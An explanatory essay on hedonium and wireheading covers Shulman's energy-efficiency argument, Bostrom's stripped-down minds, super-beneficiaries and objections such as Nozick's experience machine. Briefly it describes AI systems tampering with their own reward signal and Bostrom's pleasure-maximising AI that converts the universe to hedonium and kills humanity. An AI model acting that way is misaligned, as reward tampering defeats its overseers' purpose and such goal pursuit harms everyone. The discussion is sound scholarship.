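# Hedonium and wireheading: how far optimised matter could outdo brains at producing pleasure

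## What hedonium and wireheading are

Hedonium is hypothetical matter made up of hardware and software arranged to yield the most pleasure per unit of energy. Nobody knows how to build it. Philosophers discuss it because some utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the most happiness, suspect that matter designed for the purpose could produce many orders of magnitude more pleasure than a human brain does from the same energy. Wireheading is an older, related idea. It means producing pleasure by acting directly on a brain's reward system, the circuitry that makes things like food and company rewarding, instead of through those things.

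The main question about hedonium is how much more pleasure a joule of energy could produce in matter designed for pleasure than in a human brain. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a joule powers it for about a twentieth of a second, and much of that energy goes to tasks like keeping balance and parsing speech that have little to do with enjoyment. Some people think the designed matter would produce many orders of magnitude more pleasure per joule, while others think it would produce none, because nothing in it would feel anything.

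### The words

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, introduced the term "hedonium" in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, a short post published on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium in March 2012. He defined it as "computronium optimized to produce maximum pleasure per unit of energy" and called the counterpart that produces the most pain per unit of energy "dolorium". The two words come from "hedonistic" and "dolorous".

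EA Forum's *Hedonium*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits Shulman with the word (an earlier version credits him with "dolorium" too). But it defines hedonium slightly differently, as an arrangement of the universe's resources for producing pleasurable experience, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Under this definition, hedonium is a state of the whole universe, whereas Shulman defined it as a material with a certain efficiency. Shulman's definition is more useful for comparing pleasure per joule, because it applies to even a small amount of material.

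Either way, hedonium is defined as whatever arrangement of matter turns out to be best at producing pleasure, so we can't infer from the definition how good that arrangement is. If brains were already close to the limit, hedonium would look a lot like a brain.

Shulman's definition uses the term "computronium", which EA Forum's *Computronium* describes as physical resources in the best arrangement for computing. Gildert, in *Why “Computronium” is really “Unobtanium”*, says this would mean every atom doing useful computational work and the system wasting as little energy as possible as heat. Hedonium is then computronium running one particular sort of program, so the same hardware playing chess or forecasting the weather wouldn't be hedonium.

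Science News' *Computronium*, a magazine feature dated 17 February 1990, predates the usual account of the word's origin, which is that Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT coined it in 1991. According to Sophia Chen, who reported on the field for the American Physical Society, the term they coined that year was "programmable matter". They used it for CAM-8, a machine they had designed to run cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that all update by the same local rule. Margolus did use "computronium" later. His *Crystalline Computation* (1998) uses it for a material built out of molecular-scale computing elements, with a reference to a chapter he wrote in 1992. The word may well have come out of their circle, but the 1991 credit looks like a mix-up between the two terms.

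"Utilitronium" is an older and broader term than hedonium. *Utilitronium*, a wiki entry on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, defines it by analogy with computronium (matter optimal for computing) as fairly homogeneous matter that is optimal for utility. What it consists of depends on what is valued. It would be paperclips for an agent that values only paperclips, hedonium for a utilitarian who values only pleasure, and whatever satisfies the most preferences for a utilitarian who values preference satisfaction. According to the entry, no homogeneous arrangement of matter would be best for more complex values, so there may be no utilitronium for somebody who values friendship, discovery and art as well as pleasure. The entry also describes a "utilitronium shockwave", in which all matter is converted into utilitronium as fast as possible, with the conversion spreading from its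 starting point at close to the speed of light.

Nobody seems to know who coined "utilitronium". The edit history at LessWrong (2010), a discussion site on rationality and AI, shows that a user created a page for the word on 7 June 2010, almost two years before Shulman's post. A note with the page said that the word was hard to find by searching but had come up in comments on the site. David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering through biotechnology, often uses the word. In *Social Media Pre-2014*, a collection of Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013, Pearce (2013) argues that classical utilitarianism requires turning all matter into utilitronium. Those posts came after the LessWrong page, so they are evidence that he adopted the word but not that he invented it.

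### Three things people call wireheading

The experiments behind wireheading are older than the word. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever for a pulse of current to certain parts of their brains. Science fiction picked up the idea, and Larry Niven's stories have "wireheads", people with an implant that feeds current to the pleasure centre. Reference works usually date the word to his 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy". A contributor to *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a Straight Dope message-board thread, found only "current addiction" in that story, but found "wirehead" in a Niven story of 1973. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but anyone with the two stories can check it. The word had moved from fiction into advocacy by 1999, when BLTC Research (1999), a group that promotes Pearce's programme, launched the website wireheading.com.

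Since then the word has spread over at least three quite different situations.

The original form of wireheading is an electrode in the reward system of a living person or rat. Everything else stays the same, including the memories and the body, which still needs food. The familiar horror of wireheading comes from this arrangement, in which Niven's addicts mostly die of neglect because nothing else seems worth getting up for compared with the current. Energy use barely changes, since a human brain still uses 20 watts.

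Another is a brain rebuilt to be happy all the time, without a wire, by raising its hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good and bad events. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, favours a version in which moods would still go up and down in response to the world, but over a much higher range. He thinks it would leave most of a person's values, memories and preferences in place. Whether raising the set-point counts as wireheading is debatable. It acts directly on the reward system, but people would still enjoy the things they enjoyed before, and they might be quite able to hold down a job.

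The kind of program most relevant to hedonium contains little besides pleasure. Shulman, on Reflective Disequilibrium, describes two steps towards making one. First, very efficient computers could run emulations of animal nervous systems using far less energy than the animals do. A designer could then streamline the conscious software until it had only the features that produce the most pleasure on the given hardware. The pleasure need not interrupt the life of an earlier person, although Shulman mentions that some agents might choose to turn themselves into hedonium or to split off a copy that does.

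Objections and evidence about one of these situations often don't apply to the others. Starving at the lever is a problem for the electrode but has no obvious relevance to a program without a body. Pearce suggests that utilitronium appeals to almost no one partly because people expect to lose themselves in it. If someone's matter became undifferentiated bliss, the bliss intuitively wouldn't be theirs. This worry counts against converting people, much less against raising their set-point, and not at all against making hedonium out of an uninhabited asteroid. The electrode experiments involve brains in which everything else is still working, so a patient's smile when the current comes on doesn't show that the stimulated circuit would enjoy anything if it ran alone.

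Machine-learning writers use "wireheading" in a different sense, for a system that tampers with its own reward signal to collect the reward without doing the task. The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure* describes this behaviour.

### The theories in the background

The claim that hedonium would be enormously valuable requires a fairly strong version of the idea that pleasure is worth having. It starts from hedonism about well-being, the view that a life goes well for whoever lives it to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes ethical hedonism, a claim about what has value, from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people. Jeremy Bentham held both. The case for hedonium needs only a claim about value, so it doesn't depend on whether people want only pleasure.

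In its simplest form, ethical hedonism holds that all and only pleasure is good in itself, and all and only pain is bad in itself. Knowledge and friendship then matter only for the pleasure they contain or bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, pleasure is good whenever anyone has it, even pleasure in something worthless. Some hedonists accept this, and others build more complicated theories to soften it. A hedonist who accepts it will find it hard to object to hedonium on the grounds that its pleasure isn't about anything in particular.

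"Pleasure" in this literature covers tranquillity, gratitude and relief as well as ecstasy, so hedonium need not be the endless orgasm people often picture. Philosophers dispute what pleasure is. On one account, which Bentham and John Stuart Mill seem to have held, it is a feeling or a quality of feeling. On another, which goes back to Franz Brentano, it is an attitude towards an object, so delight is always delight in something, such as a piece of news. The difference could affect how much computation hedonium needs, because if Brentano was right, even the simplest program would have to represent something for its pleasure to be about.

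Hedonism has two main rivals as a theory of well-being. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not getting it feels good. On many versions of the theory, a novelist who wants readers after her death is better off if she gets them. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. The lists usually include pleasure alongside knowledge, friendship and achievement, so an objective-list theorist can agree that hedonium would have some value but deny that it would have much.

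A theory of well-being covers what is good for a being, but not whether adding more beings makes the world better. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being across all beings, so a new happy being adds to the total just as an improvement to an existing life does. Combined with hedonism, this gives hedonistic total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of pleasure minus pain. A utilitarian who cared about average well-being, or only about people who will exist whatever we do, could accept every claim about hedonium's efficiency and still draw quite different conclusions about how much of it to make.

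Functionalism is the theory that mental states depend on what a system does, not on what it is made of, much as a clock is anything that keeps time, whether it uses a spring or a quartz crystal. If functionalism is right, and a computer can carry out the relevant functions, then a program could feel pleasure. If pleasure instead depends on something special to living tissue, computronium might perfectly simulate a brain in a state of pleasure without feeling any. Designed matter might still produce pleasure better than the brain does, but it would have to be biological, and most of the figures about computers would not apply.

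### A formula

For anyone who grants functionalism, the question about the two joules breaks up into parts:

**pleasure produced = energy used × operations per joule × pleasure per operation**

An operation is one elementary step of a computation. If there is such a thing as a hedon, a unit of pleasure, the units work out: joules, times operations per joule, times hedons per operation, gives hedons. The "hedons per joule" that Shulman writes about on Reflective Disequilibrium is the second factor times the third, and his "hedons per computation" is the third by itself. With one joule on each side the energy cancels, and hedonium's advantage over the brain is

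**advantage = (operations per joule in hedonium ÷ operations per joule in the brain) × (pleasure per operation in hedonium ÷ pleasure per operation in the brain)**

As a hypothetical example, if the hardware does a million times as many operations per joule as a brain, and a leaner program produces a hundred times as much pleasure per operation, the system produces a hundred million times as much pleasure per joule. If each operation instead produces only a millionth as much pleasure as one in a brain, the same hardware does no better than a brain. If the program feels nothing, the system produces no pleasure however efficient the hardware is, so whether the program is conscious can matter more than any physical limit on computation.

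Physics and computer engineering bear on operations per joule because they set limits on how little energy a computation can use. One is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that erasing one bit must release at a given temperature. Pleasure per operation is a question for neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Neuroscience can help show how much of a brain takes part in pleasure, and so how much a designer could leave out. Whether what remained would feel anything is at least as much a philosophical question as a scientific one.

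The formula works only if "operation" means the same thing in both places. A neuroscientist might count a signal crossing a synapse as one operation, while an engineer might count a single transistor switching, and it may take a great many of the engineer's operations to reproduce one of the neuroscientist's. Multiplying a figure in one unit by a figure in the other gives a meaningless number. The formula also assumes that pleasure per operation is fixed, so that twice the computation gives twice the pleasure, and people have challenged this assumption.

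The formula doesn't address two disputes. The first is whether pleasure is what matters. An objective-list theorist could accept every factor and their product, and still think that turning a galaxy into hedonium would waste it. The second is whether pleasure can be summed at all, within a life or across separate minds. Shulman concedes that any "measurement" of pleasure and pain (his quotation marks) brings in premises about definitions and values. Perhaps pleasures can be ranked but have no unit, so that one can be greater than another but not a particular number of times greater. If so, the question of how much more pleasure hedonium would produce than brains has no numerical answer, even for someone who knows exactly what the hardware can do and what the program feels.

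## The case that optimised matter would far outdo brains

The argument for hedonium's importance goes back to the 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium in which Shulman introduced the word. He was writing for hedonistic total utilitarians who want to know how much pleasure, net of pain, the future might hold, for instance to judge how bad it would be if an asteroid wiped out humanity. He concluded that life as we know it would add very little to the total.

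### Shulman's argument

Shulman doesn't number his premises, and he takes the ones about consciousness and value for granted. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Life on Earth uses a tiny part of the available energy, so it generates pleasure and pain at a very low density compared with what technology could eventually do.
2. Ultra-efficient computers could run emulations of animal nervous systems on much less energy than the animals use.
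3. The right programs would be conscious, and would feel pleasure.
4. A designer could streamline conscious software until it had just the features that produce the most pleasure on given hardware.
5. A civilisation that colonised the galaxy might spend a nontrivial share of its resources on running such software.
6. The value of the future is the sum of all the pleasure in it minus the sum of all the pain.

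If all six hold, hedonium and dolorium would account for almost all of the total. Humans and animals on Earth, or on any other planet made habitable for them, would contribute a negligible amount. Shulman adds that even computronium used for other purposes would seem to matter orders of magnitude less.

The first premise is easy to check. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Eight billion human brains at 20 watts each use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, so the Sun could power about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ times as many brains as exist now. This gap reflects how much energy goes unused, not how efficiently brains use energy, so a civilisation that somehow ran ordinary happy brains on all that sunlight would close it too. Shulman needs the premises about hardware and software to show that hedonium would produce more pleasure than other uses of the same sunlight.

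Hedonium's share of all pleasure would depend on how efficient it is and how much of it anyone makes. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its energy on hedonium and the other 99% on minds that enjoy themselves while doing other things. If hedonium yields ten times as much pleasure per joule as those minds do, it produces only about 9% of the pleasure. At a thousand times it produces 91%, and at a million times 99.99%. The argument therefore depends on hedonium being orders of magnitude more efficient than ordinary minds, because with a smaller advantage it would dominate only if the civilisation devoted much more of its energy to it.

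It is unclear whether anyone would make even 1%. Shulman thinks quite weak benevolence could lead to more hedonium than dolorium. Hedonic Treader, a commenter under his post, doubted that there would be much of either. If many groups expand into space without coordinating, those that spend their resources on bliss will tend to lose out to those that spend them on reproducing. That seems a serious problem for a forecast of how much pleasure the galaxy will contain, but it doesn't affect how much pleasure a joule spent on hedonium would produce.

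Simon Knutsson, in a reply to Shulman, notes that comparing running energy also leaves out the cost and difficulty of producing the hardware and its software. He was discussing whether pleasure takes the same resources to produce as pain, but the point also applies to the comparison with brains, since computronium would need factories while a brain grows out of food. If the hardware ran for millions of years, the energy used to build it might be very small per joule used to run it. If it wore out in five years, the energy used to build it could matter a good deal.

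Shulman writes of "conscious software" without arguing that software could be conscious. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Nick Bostrom had already made the kind of assumption Shulman needs. He assumes that a computer would generate subjective experiences if it replicated the structure of a brain's computations in fine enough detail, such as down to individual synapses, and he describes this assumption as quite widely accepted. But it covers a program that copies everything a brain does at that level of detail, and the streamlined program would leave most of that out. Someone could accept Bostrom's assumption and still think that the streamlined program would feel nothing.

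### How a designer might strip down a mind

Bostrom (2014, p. 140) describes what the streamlining would involve, which Shulman doesn't do. The description comes from a passage in *Superintelligence* about how hard it is to give an AI a safe goal. He imagines an AI that has hedonism as its final goal and sets out to fill the universe with hedonium. It builds computronium and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Then it looks for ways to get more euphoria out of the same hardware, and Bostrom lists four.

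Optimised matter could leave out every mental faculty that isn't essential to feeling pleasure. Bostrom's examples are memory, sensory perception, executive function (the ability to plan and to hold back impulses) and language, which might leave little besides reward circuitry. A program for the pleasure of a warm bath wouldn't need to see the bathroom, know the word "bath" or decide when to get out. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later suggested why some of these cuts would be harmless. Much of the cortex processes high-resolution visual information, yet people who are totally blind appear to be just as aware as people with sharp eyesight. This is decent evidence about removing vision, but much weaker evidence about removing vision, memory, planning and language all at once, because a blind person still has the other three.

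The AI could also run a coarser simulation of what remained, omitting the lower-level processes inside neurons. For example, it might treat a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, ignoring the movement of ions through the cell's membrane. This would be good enough only if the experience doesn't depend on the ions themselves, which may just be how living cells happen to produce it.

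Replacing repeated computations with lookup tables could also save energy. A program that often uses the sine of 30 degrees can calculate it once, store the answer and read it back each time. Similarly, if a simulated circuit keeps receiving the same few input patterns, the program could store the circuit's responses and stop simulating it. Reading from memory also uses energy, so this helps only where the calculation would have used more.

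Finally, several minds could share most of the machinery that produces them. If a thousand minds are enjoying the same warm bath, the computer might work out the sensation of warmth once and feed it to all of them. This leaves open whether there would be a thousand pleasures or only one.

In the formula, better hardware raises the number of operations per joule, while these four savings are meant to raise the pleasure per operation. Bostrom gives no figures, but the savings might multiply. Suppose that reward circuitry accounts for 1% of a brain's computation, that a coarse simulation of it needs a tenth as many operations as a detailed one, and that lookup tables halve what is left. The program would then need 1/2,000 of the operations. If it produced as much pleasure as the whole brain, pleasure per operation would rise by a factor of 2,000. That is a big assumption, since the pleasure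 might shrink along with the computation. The savings may also overlap, because a coarse simulation could already have removed the repeated calculations that a table would replace.

Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares wireheading with a digital alternative. An AI told to make people happy might implant electrodes in their pleasure centres, but he thinks this would be a relatively inefficient way to maximise their pleasure. He finds it more plausible that the AI would upload their minds to a computer, give them the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of the resulting ecstasy and play it on a loop on fast hardware.

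Bostrom says it is unclear how desirable such tricks would be, and warns that an AI with a slightly wrong criterion for pleasure could strip out something essential and fill the universe with processes that feel nothing. In a later passage, which the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Bostrom points out that simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so an AI that maximised pleasure would probably kill us all. He says he would be inclined to keep at least the Milky Way for humans and other animals. So he seems to accept that hedonium would be far more efficient than brains, but to reject the idea that everything should become hedonium.

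### Nine routes to a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom make a broader argument that doesn't depend on hedonism or on very simple minds. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everybody to it. Shulman and Bostrom drop the word "monster" because they think it might be offensive to the beings in question. A super-beneficiary might have friends, projects and opinions, so hedonium would be an extreme case at most. They list nine ways in which digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, could get far more well-being out of resources than humans do:

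- **Reproductive capacity:** software can copy itself as fast as hardware becomes available.
- **Cost of living:** a digital mind may need fewer resources to keep going at a given standard of living.
- **Subjective speed:** a mind on faster hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year.
- **Hedonic skew:** it could spend much more of its time in pleasure and less in pain.
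- **Hedonic range:** it might feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce.
- **Inexpensive preferences:** it might want things that are trivially easy to provide, such as that there be at least fourteen stars.
- **Preference strength:** it might want things more strongly than any human does.
- **Objective-list goods and flourishing:** it could have more knowledge, deeper friendships or greater achievements.
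- **Mind scale:** the most efficient size for a mind may be much larger or much smaller than a human one.

Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, five times what the brain uses, and also needs housing and transport. A digital mind could meet the equivalent needs with virtual goods, which tend to be cheaper. It also wouldn't suffer from bad weather, pollution, disease or ageing, so nobody would have to spend money protecting it from them. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life for the same energy.

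That figure is only an illustration, and the evidence for the general claim is thin. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers, who wrote about the paper for the research firm Arb, complains that it calls cheaper digital subsistence "plausible" without giving much argument or citing a source. He thinks people who speculate about the long-term future often assume it, and that somebody should check. He has a point, because falling hardware prices don't show how much hardware a mind needs, and no one has yet run a human mind on a computer and measured the electricity it used. The saving on housing and medicine looks more certain, although it doesn't make the mind itself any more efficient than a brain.

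Hedonic skew is about how pleasure and pain are spread over a life. According to Shulman and Bostrom, human psychology evolved to produce pleasure and pain where they motivated behaviour that helped our ancestors reproduce, not to maximise well-being. Our pleasures are therefore limited. Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, and libido the pleasure of sex. The pleasure of having higher status than other people is scarce because not everybody can be above average. Boredom and tolerance reduce most other pleasures, so a stimulus delights us less with repetition and a permanently comfortable life stops feeling especially good.

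These limits make sense for an animal. One that enjoyed its fiftieth mouthful as much as its first might go on eating when it should be looking for water or a mate. A designer who only wanted a mind to feel good would have no reason to copy these limits, and could leave out boredom, tolerance and most of the pain, and let intense pleasure continue for as long as the program ran. Shulman and Bostrom think technology could also do a lot for human brains, but with greater drawbacks. It might take surgery or elaborate fine-tuning with drugs, and radical changes could destroy the person's identity or other things we value about being human. Designing a mind from scratch avoids the risk to identity, because there is no existing person to change.

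One of Mathers's objections is that a mind that never tired of anything might not be able to function, since it could get stuck repeating the same pleasure. This is a reasonable worry about a digital mind that is supposed to do a job, but it hardly matters for hedonium, which has nothing else to do. Mathers grants that, if hedonism is true, a mind stuck in this way might still count as a super-beneficiary. He thinks the problem is more serious if the best lives need a balance of different goods, because a mind that never tires of one good has little reason to move on to the next.

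A bigger limitation is that removing satiety and boredom would not take a person beyond their best moments. If those moments are a hundred times as pleasant as their average moment, keeping the person at their best all the time would multiply their pleasure by only a hundred. Getting further this way would require pleasures beyond the human range, which Shulman and Bostrom call more speculative. Pearce imagines bliss orders of magnitude more intense than the best orgasm, but imagining it doesn't show that any physical system could produce it. Mathers is somewhat sceptical that the greatest possible intensity of pleasure differs between conscious minds.

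### Does it help that there are so many routes?

Shulman and Bostrom argue that at least one of the nine routes is likelier to work than any particular route is, and that together they make a "fairly robust case" that super-beneficiaries will be feasible once technology is mature. They don't claim to know which routes will work. Their logic is sound, though limited. If each of nine routes had a 30% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%.

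A hedonist can't use all nine routes, though. Cheap preferences, strong preferences and objective-list goods matter on other theories of well-being, and are listed partly to show that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one theory. If we also set aside reproductive capacity, for reasons Mathers gives, five routes are left. If each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works falls to about 83%.

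The five aren't independent either, because for a hedonist they all require that digital minds can feel pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom say in a footnote that they are assuming a suitably built AI could be conscious. If there were only a 50% chance that digital minds can feel pleasure, the 83% would drop to about 42%, and adding more routes could never bring it above 50%. Even a small advantage over humans would also count as superhuman efficiency, so the chance that some route works is higher than the chance that hedonium beats brains a millionfold.

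*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a more abstract reason to expect a large gap. If value adds up across separate parcels of resources, then some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. Forethought expects this arrangement to be far better than almost all others, because many things, such as wealth and scientific citations, have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are enormously larger than the rest. The intensity of experiences may be distributed this way too. In one survey the paper cites, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

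That's weak support for a gap of many orders of magnitude. People are more or less guessing when they put numbers on such things, and a factor of two within one life is far smaller than a factor of a million between a brain and designed matter. The abstract argument is better, but it doesn't show what the best arrangement would look like. Forethought suggests it might be something as big as a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, which sounds more like hedonium.

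### One great beneficiary or many small ones

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers also argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate how efficient a being is with how large a population is. They define a super-beneficiary as a single being that is better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being. But the first route they list is fast reproduction, through which digital minds could come to outnumber us. A large population doesn't show that any member of it is especially efficient. Mathers adds that it also doesn't show that the population as a whole is more efficient than humanity, only that it might contain more well-being in total.

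Suppose a million digital minds each use as much energy as a human and are exactly as happy. Together they have a million times as much pleasure as one human, but they use a million times as much energy, so the pleasure per joule is the same. Mathers is open to the possibility that the passage is simply in the wrong section. The paper's abstract does distinguish between the benefits that mass-produced minds could collectively derive from small amounts of resources and the benefits that individual minds could derive. And Mathers's *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (2022) doesn't include reproduction among its reasons to expect super-beneficiaries.

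It's a good objection to the list but does little damage to the argument for hedonium. A hedonistic total utilitarian adds up pleasure regardless of how many beings feel it. If a joule in hedonium yields a million hedons, it doesn't matter whether one mind feels them all or a million minds feel one each. The objection does show that reproductive capacity can't explain why hedonium would be more efficient than a brain. It can only help to explain how hardware might fill up with happy programs quickly. Whether one mind or many feel the pleasure would matter much more to someone who thinks we should compare people's claims one at a time, so that a large benefit to one being can outweigh any number of tiny benefits to others. They might be moved by a single utility monster but not by a galaxy full of very small pleasures.

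### What sort of claim each premise makes

Three of Shulman's premises are empirical. Life is known to use very little of the available energy. Whether computers could run nervous systems on much less energy than animals use is a question for physics, engineering and neuroscience. The premise that a civilisation would devote substantial resources to hedonium is a forecast about what future agents will want and what they could do under competition.

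The premise that the right programs would feel pleasure is about consciousness. The premise about streamlining is partly empirical and partly about consciousness, because an engineer could measure how many operations a cut saves but not whether the program still feels pleasure.

The last premise, that the value of the future is its total pleasure minus its total pain, is a claim about value, and someone who rejects it can still accept Shulman's other five.

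## The case that pleasure alone is not enough

Many philosophers reject Shulman's last premise, which is about value. They could grant that a lump of hedonium feels more bliss than everyone who has ever lived, and still think that a universe full of it would be nearly worthless, because nobody in it would know anything, make anything or love anyone.

### The oyster and the electrode

The objection is at least as old as Plato. In *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would be content to spend his life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without memory, knowledge, true belief or the power of reasoning. Protarchus could not remember having enjoyed himself, realise that he was enjoying himself now, or work out that he would enjoy himself later. Socrates tells him that this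 would be the life of a jellyfish or a shelled sea creature, and Protarchus has no answer. The faculties that Socrates removes overlap a good deal with those that Bostrom's AI would strip out to save energy.

Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, turned this into a choice between two lives in his 1997 guide to Mill's utilitarianism. A soul waiting to be born can become the composer Joseph Haydn, who has a successful and enjoyable life and dies at 77, or an oyster. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, something like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but it can live for as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains a million units of pleasure and the oyster gets one a day, the oyster overtakes him after about 2,700 years. A hedonist who just adds up pleasure has to say that the soul should choose the oyster if it will live longer than that. Most people would still choose Haydn, however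 long the oyster lived.

Hedonists can answer the oyster objection by holding, as some do, that a long enough stretch of intense pleasure is worth more than any stretch of mild pleasure, as Theron Pummer notes in *Lopsided Lives* (2017). This answer doesn't count against hedonium if hedonium is ecstatic, but it would count against hedonium made up of vast numbers of faint pleasures.

Plato's version is harder to answer, since Protarchus gets the greatest pleasures there are. Hedonists tend to reply that we can't imagine pleasures far beyond our own, so we picture a dull sea creature and recoil from the dullness. Pearce points out that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or that they lose their sense of identity during it. That is a fair point about our imaginations, but if we can't imagine such pleasure, hedonists and their critics are both poor judges of whether it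 would be enough. People playing slot machines also want to keep going, so wanting an experience to continue is weak evidence that it's good.

Hedonists have a better argument from pain. An hour of agony would be terrible for a creature with no memory, language or plans, and few people think the creature would have to know anything for its agony to matter. It isn't obvious why bliss should be different. A critic can say that good and bad aren't symmetrical in this way, but would then need to explain why.

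J. J. C. Smart, a leading twentieth-century utilitarian, discussed a case closer to wireheading in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams. With Olds and Milner's rats in mind, he imagined people who work a few hours a week and spend the rest of their time at a switch, electrifying various parts of their brains. Smart didn't much like the idea. He admitted he wanted to say that humans were made for higher things, though he knew evolution hadn't made us for anything.

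His defence of utilitarianism was partly practical. Some pleasures lead to more pleasure later, for oneself and others, and the pleasures of science or poetry do this far better than an electrode does. A utilitarian can therefore prefer complicated pleasures without thinking them better in themselves. This argument works for a society that needs its members to get things done, but not against hedonium, which somebody else would build and power, and whose pleasure doesn't need to lead to anything.

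Smart also argued that "happy" is partly a word of approval. In his view, when we call people happy, we mean that they are contented and enjoying themselves, and that we would be content to be in their state. If he's right, our reluctance to call the electrode operator happy reveals our attitude towards that life and doesn't show that the life lacks something. But his argument doesn't show that the attitude is mistaken, so a critic can still object to such a life.

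### Nozick's machine

A year later Robert Nozick published the thought experiment that many philosophers came to regard as the refutation of hedonism. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a machine that gives you any experience you want. You float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, and it feels exactly as though you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Other people can plug in too, so you don't have to stay out for their sake. You come out every two years to choose the next batch of experiences. In a 1989 version, you choose the experiences for your whole life at once and then forget choosing them.

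Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug into his experience machine, and thought we would have good reasons. We want to write a novel, not just have the experience of writing one. We also want to be brave, kind or clever, and he thought that somebody floating in a tank isn't any particular sort of person.

People's refusal to enter the experience machine doesn't prove that hedonism is false, because most people could want something that isn't good for them. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi prefers to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Many people value living in touch with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is supposed to be that it really is good for them. A hedonist can therefore answer the argument by finding a better explanation.

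The machine gives its users the experience of friendship, discovery and struggle without the real thing. Hedonium might lack these experiences too, so someone who would happily plug into the machine could still object to hedonium. Nozick's question is also about what is best for you, not what the universe should contain. Buscicchi notes that a hedonistic utilitarian might refuse to plug in, because by staying out she could persuade two other people to plug in.

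### What people choose when the question changes

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the question by asking people whether they would leave an experience machine if they discovered they were already in one. Felipe De Brigard put this to students, about 24 for each version, in a study he published in 2010. Of those given no details of their real lives, 54% chose to go back to reality, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. The figure was 13% for those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% for those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

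De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they are used to, whether or not it's real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard also names risk aversion as an influence.

The prison result isn't very surprising, since almost nobody wants to go to prison. The Monaco result is more interesting, because half the students turned down a life that sounds pleasant and real. But with 24 people, a 50% result is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know, as Basil Smith objected in 2011, and that's a sensible reason to stay.

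De Brigard's question makes the machine the status quo, so any status quo bias now favours the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who got Nozick's scenario, 66 (84%) chose reality. Another scenario was about a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5% of the students given this scenario said he should choose the machine for the rest of his life. In an earlier run in 2011, 75 of 124 students (60%) said the same.

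Weijers developed the Boris case in stages from Nozick's original scenario. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), slides from a workshop talk, he breaks down the difference of 40 percentage points between the two. Tidying up Nozick's scenario accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality for another 12.

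Students' reasons also cast doubt on the original result. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophers don't seem to do better. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, which Buscicchi describes, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario in a similar way, compared with 39% of other people.

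The 2018 slides also report a newer survey of American adults recruited online. Of 140 people offered a personal machine, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. In a version where all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% of another 101 people said they should accept. Weijers takes the 42% as a problem for opponents of hedonism. But the jump to 68% suggests that much of what people value about reality is the particular people in it. A pluralist, who thinks that several different things are good for us in themselves, can accept that, because someone who cares about their actual sister, even when a machine could give them the experience of a nicer one, values something besides pleasure.

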